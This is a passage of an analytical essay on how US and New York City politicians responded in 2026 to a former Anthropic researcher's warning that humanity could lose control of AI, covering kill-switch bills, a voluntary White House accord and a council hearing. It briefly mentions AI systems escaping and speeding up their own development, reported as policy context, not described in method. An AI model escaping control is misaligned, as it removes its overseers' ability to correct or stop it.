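Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then demanded action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted the AI Kill Switch Act, his bill with a Texas Republican, which would require developers to keep a way for humans to slow or shut down their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. On 11 September, Representative Sam Liccardo circulated a letter asking House Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the coming recess and keep members in Washington until Congress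 advanced safeguards (Solender, 2026, *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings*). Eventually, 107 House Democrats made the request (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*).

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within hours. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, not to stop training models. He also promised outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's systems that employees have.

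Johnson refused to cancel the recess and sent the House home on 16 September, a day early. He said that AI companies should "self-police" and that nobody in the House knew what a law should look like. Moments earlier, he had cited a House task force's 273-page report from 2024 as proof that Congress was prepared (Shutt, *House leaves for break without action on AI, affordability*). Even without this contradiction, his argument is weak, because Congress could have required companies to report dangerous incidents, as California already does, without knowing how to prevent them. Those reports would have given Congress some of the information Johnson said it lacked.

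Johnson also called for a meeting between AI executives and the White House. At that meeting, on 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it includes no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

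### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October all 51 members of the New York City Council held a joint hearing on AI, which they rarely do on any subject. Council speaker Julie Menin had invited Coxon. He told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. Two other former insiders, Alex Turner from Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo from OpenAI, testified by video.

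OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives to the hearing after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Musk's AI company didn't comply, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena.

Menin asked each company to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20% because none of these was remotely acceptable. KSAT reports that Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer was right that even 1% is far too high. But the difference between 1% and 20% matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to ask for audits or stop a training run. A company that can't estimate the risk also can't show that it has made the risk small enough.

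The New York City Council was considering several bills. One would ban the sale or use of certain AI models in the city unless an outside body had validated them and a human could shut them down, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. Another would let anyone complain that a company had broken the city's AI rules and receive 25% of whatever the city recovered as a result, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*.

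These bills would do little about the danger Coxon described, because a model trained and run in another state could still escape. Coxon told the council that kill switches might help in the short term but that the world needed a slowdown in frontier development.

### What governments had adopted by December

By early December, the accord was the only national measure to have come out of the September warnings. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) is the table's main source for the three main bills in Congress.

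| Measure | What it would do | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary controls and audits | Signed on 29 September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require a way for humans to slow or shut down AI systems | Introduced in the House |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Create a federal regulator and independent evaluations, without binding safety standards | Bill released |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Bill released |
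| SAFE AI Act | Put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast models improve | Discussion draft |
| New York City's AI package | Outside validation, shutdown controls, protection for whistleblowers | Under consideration in October |

The accord may prove firmer than it looked. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But without agreed standards, a company could hire a lenient auditor.

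The bills are better evidence that the warnings affected policy. All three main bills would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, which has a Republican sponsor, is the first bill to deal directly with AI systems that speed up their own development, an issue both Coxon and Amodei had stressed. But most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, which could be too late by Coxon's account.

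The Democrats' victory in November improved these bills' prospects, though Trump could still veto them. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Congress hasn't agreed on the core of a bill or on whether the bill should override state laws. House Democrats haven't decided whether to create a select committee on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

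### Why this warning spread

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had spent years warning that AI could cause extinction. "The message never broke containment until now," he said in an article carried by the Hindustan Times. The day after Coxon resigned, Soares sold more books than he usually does in a week. The filmmaker Daniel Roher released a documentary on AI risk in March and had expected it to have a bigger impact. In Britain, ControlAI needed about a year of briefings to win its first 100 supporters in Parliament.

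Expertise alone doesn't explain why politicians listened to Coxon, since other experts had spoken out before him. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in 2024 and publicly criticised the company's approach to safety. He was more senior than Coxon and knew more about the problem. Yet *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) puts the views of Coxon's thread at 169 million by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation received, which implies about 6 million for Leike. Views are a crude measure, since one person can account for several, but a gap this large needs an explanation other than expertise.

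More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Amodei was one of them, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Together the signatories had far more technical knowledge than one pretraining researcher, but their letter didn't prompt anything like the rush in Congress that followed his resignation. Another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, quit about two weeks before Amodei's essay and also said that AI companies were neglecting safety, as Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes*. His departure seems to have attracted much less notice.

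Coxon's choice of words probably helped. The July letter called for tools to pace "automated AI development", a phrase few voters would understand. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone, and he had left his job to say so. The press was also receptive. The Wall Street Journal published his warning on the day he resigned, and he soon appeared on CNN.

Recent security incidents had also made Coxon's claims easier to believe, especially the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI had disclosed in July. Without that attack, his forecast would have had much less to support it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal each wrote to Altman about the attack in the first days of the uproar, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Amodei gave the attack and AI's growing ability to improve itself as his two main reasons for wanting a slowdown.

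Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon's posts, so agreement from company leaders can't explain the first burst of proposals. Their agreement did make the warnings harder to dismiss afterwards. When House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries argued against the recess on 14 September, he cited concerns from experts within the industry. The leaders had also been moving in this direction before Coxon resigned. Anthropic had called for slowing or suspending development in June, and Altman had raised the possibility in July. On 6 September the writer Robin Sloan described an emerging consensus in the industry on a slowdown (Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*). Amodei would therefore probably have published something similar before long, but Coxon may have prompted him to publish sooner.

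The approaching election gave Democrats a reason to accuse Republicans of going on holiday during an emergency, and all 107 members Stan counted as supporting the recess request were Democrats. It also gave Johnson a reason to send his members home to campaign. But the Democrats drafted detailed bills after they had won, which suggests that their concern was not only a campaign tactic.

Earlier campaigns and legislators' own work also mattered, though it is hard to say how much. Lieu could name a bill within days because he already had one. A congressman with no bill to support and no staff who had studied the subject could have done little more than express alarm.

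These explanations make it unlikely that credentials alone produced the response. Critics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Unlike campaigners, Coxon could report that his colleagues expressed the same fear in private, and some of them confirmed it within hours. He had firsthand knowledge of what insiders believe, but no special evidence that those beliefs are correct. He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

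### How an experiment could separate the message from the messenger

Comparing Coxon with Leike or the July signatories can't settle how much standing matters, because the news, the wording and the election calendar all differed. The experiments on state legislators weren't about AI, though Bergan's work suggests that constituents gain some credibility by citing evidence.

A direct test would be to send every state legislator the same short warning about AI and change only the sender. A randomly chosen third would hear from a former AI researcher, another third from a constituent with no credentials, and the rest from a constituent who quoted the researcher. Every message would ask for a 15-minute call.

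There are about 7,400 state legislators, so each group would have nearly 2,500. If around 10% of offices normally agreed to a call, a difference of about 1.7 percentage points between two groups would be larger than chance usually produces. The result for the group that heard from a constituent quoting the researcher would be the most useful to campaigners. If that group agreed to calls as often as the researcher's own group, a non-expert could get most of the benefit of expertise by quoting an expert.

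### Had politicians really never heard from a researcher?

Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, told The Wall Street Journal that this was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher", which is hard to believe if taken literally. In March 2023 Merve Hickok, who studies AI policy, told the House Oversight Committee that the country lacked the laws and expertise to manage AI. That July, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Amodei warned a Senate subcommittee about the dangers of advanced AI.

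In autumn 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised nine "AI Insight Forums" for senators, including one about doomsday scenarios. All nine were closed to the press and the public. Hickok and Rotenberg had objected in a June 2023 letter with Encode, which asked Schumer to hold public hearings and include people harmed by badly designed AI systems. They complain that technology executives got extraordinary access and that the resulting report emphasised funding and contained little about guardrails.

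Silverman's claim is more plausible if he meant an ordinary researcher speaking bluntly to everyone at once. Most members of Congress don't sit on the committees that held those hearings, and House members didn't take part in the Senate's forums. By September 2026, a busy representative could easily have never listened to anyone who had trained a frontier model.

Hickok and Rotenberg argue that secrecy helped keep laws from passing, because the public never learned why they were needed. This may be partly true, but bereaved parents testified in public in 2025 and Congress still hasn't passed a chatbot law. The forums do show that contact with experts isn't enough, since senators met many of them in 2023 and passed no rules for frontier models. In September 2026 the executives again had the most important access, since they had lunch with the president and signed the accord on the same day.

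### Doubts about the warning and its motives

Senator Ted Cruz and White House adviser David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Coxon said that he had consulted others who had left AI companies but that the decision was his own.

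Coxon had no obvious financial motive. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He may have wanted publicity or hoped to help one party, but even a coordinated warning can be true, and some of his colleagues had repeated it while still working at Anthropic. That week, Cruz said of AI, "This is scary stuff", and hoped to make progress on a bill against nuclear and biological threats.

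Coxon's credentials did not convince every Democrat either. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The Wall Street Journal called the view that AI will cause extinction a fringe opinion among industry experts. That may be fair for people who think extinction is certain, but it is misleading as a description of serious concern, because Hubinger puts the chance above 10% and Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. A government would normally act on a much smaller risk of a disaster this large.

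### Whether present harms were crowded out

Some activists thought the New York hearing was about the wrong dangers. Before it took place, the Tech Action Working Group of the city's Democratic Socialists (DSA) published a guide to testifying, *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026). The group objected that Menin had given technology companies a platform to discuss extinction "in the distant future", while New Yorkers were already dealing with facial recognition, rising electricity bills and software that screens job applicants. They got the timing wrong, since Coxon had warned about this decade, but they were right that people suffering now deserve a hearing.

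The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, made a milder version of the argument. EPIC (2026) urged the council to address harms that already affect New Yorkers, but also treated the insiders' concerns as urgent. Its link to its testimony starts almost nine hours into the video of the hearing. The former insiders had testified first, when reporters and council members were most likely to be paying attention.

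An organiser can avoid this by changing the order of speakers. At a state hearing described in a New York State Senate (2026) report, the chair put labour representatives on the first panel because her committee saw workers as essential partners. Menin could have started with a tenant or a warehouse worker and still heard from Coxon that morning.

It is much less clear that talk of extinction kept the council from acting on present harms. In November 2025 it had already created an office to oversee the city's own use of AI (New York City Council, 2025). In November 2026 it voted 44 to 5 to ban surveillance pricing, in which businesses use personal data to charge people different prices for the same thing (Common Dreams, *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*). Surveillance pricing was one of the topics the Democratic Socialists had suggested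 for testimony. Public testimony may have helped, but Menin sponsored the ban herself and probably needed little persuading. The bill on validating AI models also covers privacy and disparate impact, meaning worse results for some groups than others, so an outside evaluator could look for both discrimination and loss of control.

### How the public used the opening

Ordinary people soon began raising the subject with legislators. Two days after Coxon resigned, two parents approached Representative Josh Gottheimer at his daughter's field hockey match in New Jersey and asked him what was going on with AI. Others sent him the news article about Coxon. Gottheimer already worked on AI bills, but they showed him that the issue had reached people who don't normally follow it.

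The campaign group 5 Calls made such contact easier with a telephone script, *Demand Federal Regulation of AI*. Callers give their name and postcode and choose up to three requests, such as support for the AI Kill Switch Act or hearings on companies' admissions that their systems had escaped. The page cites warnings from Amodei, Altman and Musk, so callers don't have to argue that AI is dangerous themselves. They can ask why Congress won't act when the people building AI say it is dangerous. The Democratic Socialists instead told New Yorkers that they didn't need to be AI experts and should describe what AI was doing to their own jobs, schools and bills. The council let anyone testify in person, by video or in writing for up to three days after the hearing.

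Citing an expert doesn't always persuade people. Patrece Lucas, a mental health counsellor in Detroit, sent Coxon's CNN interview to her group chats to support her view that people trust AI too much. A few friends agreed with her, but she said others "think I'm the weird friend".
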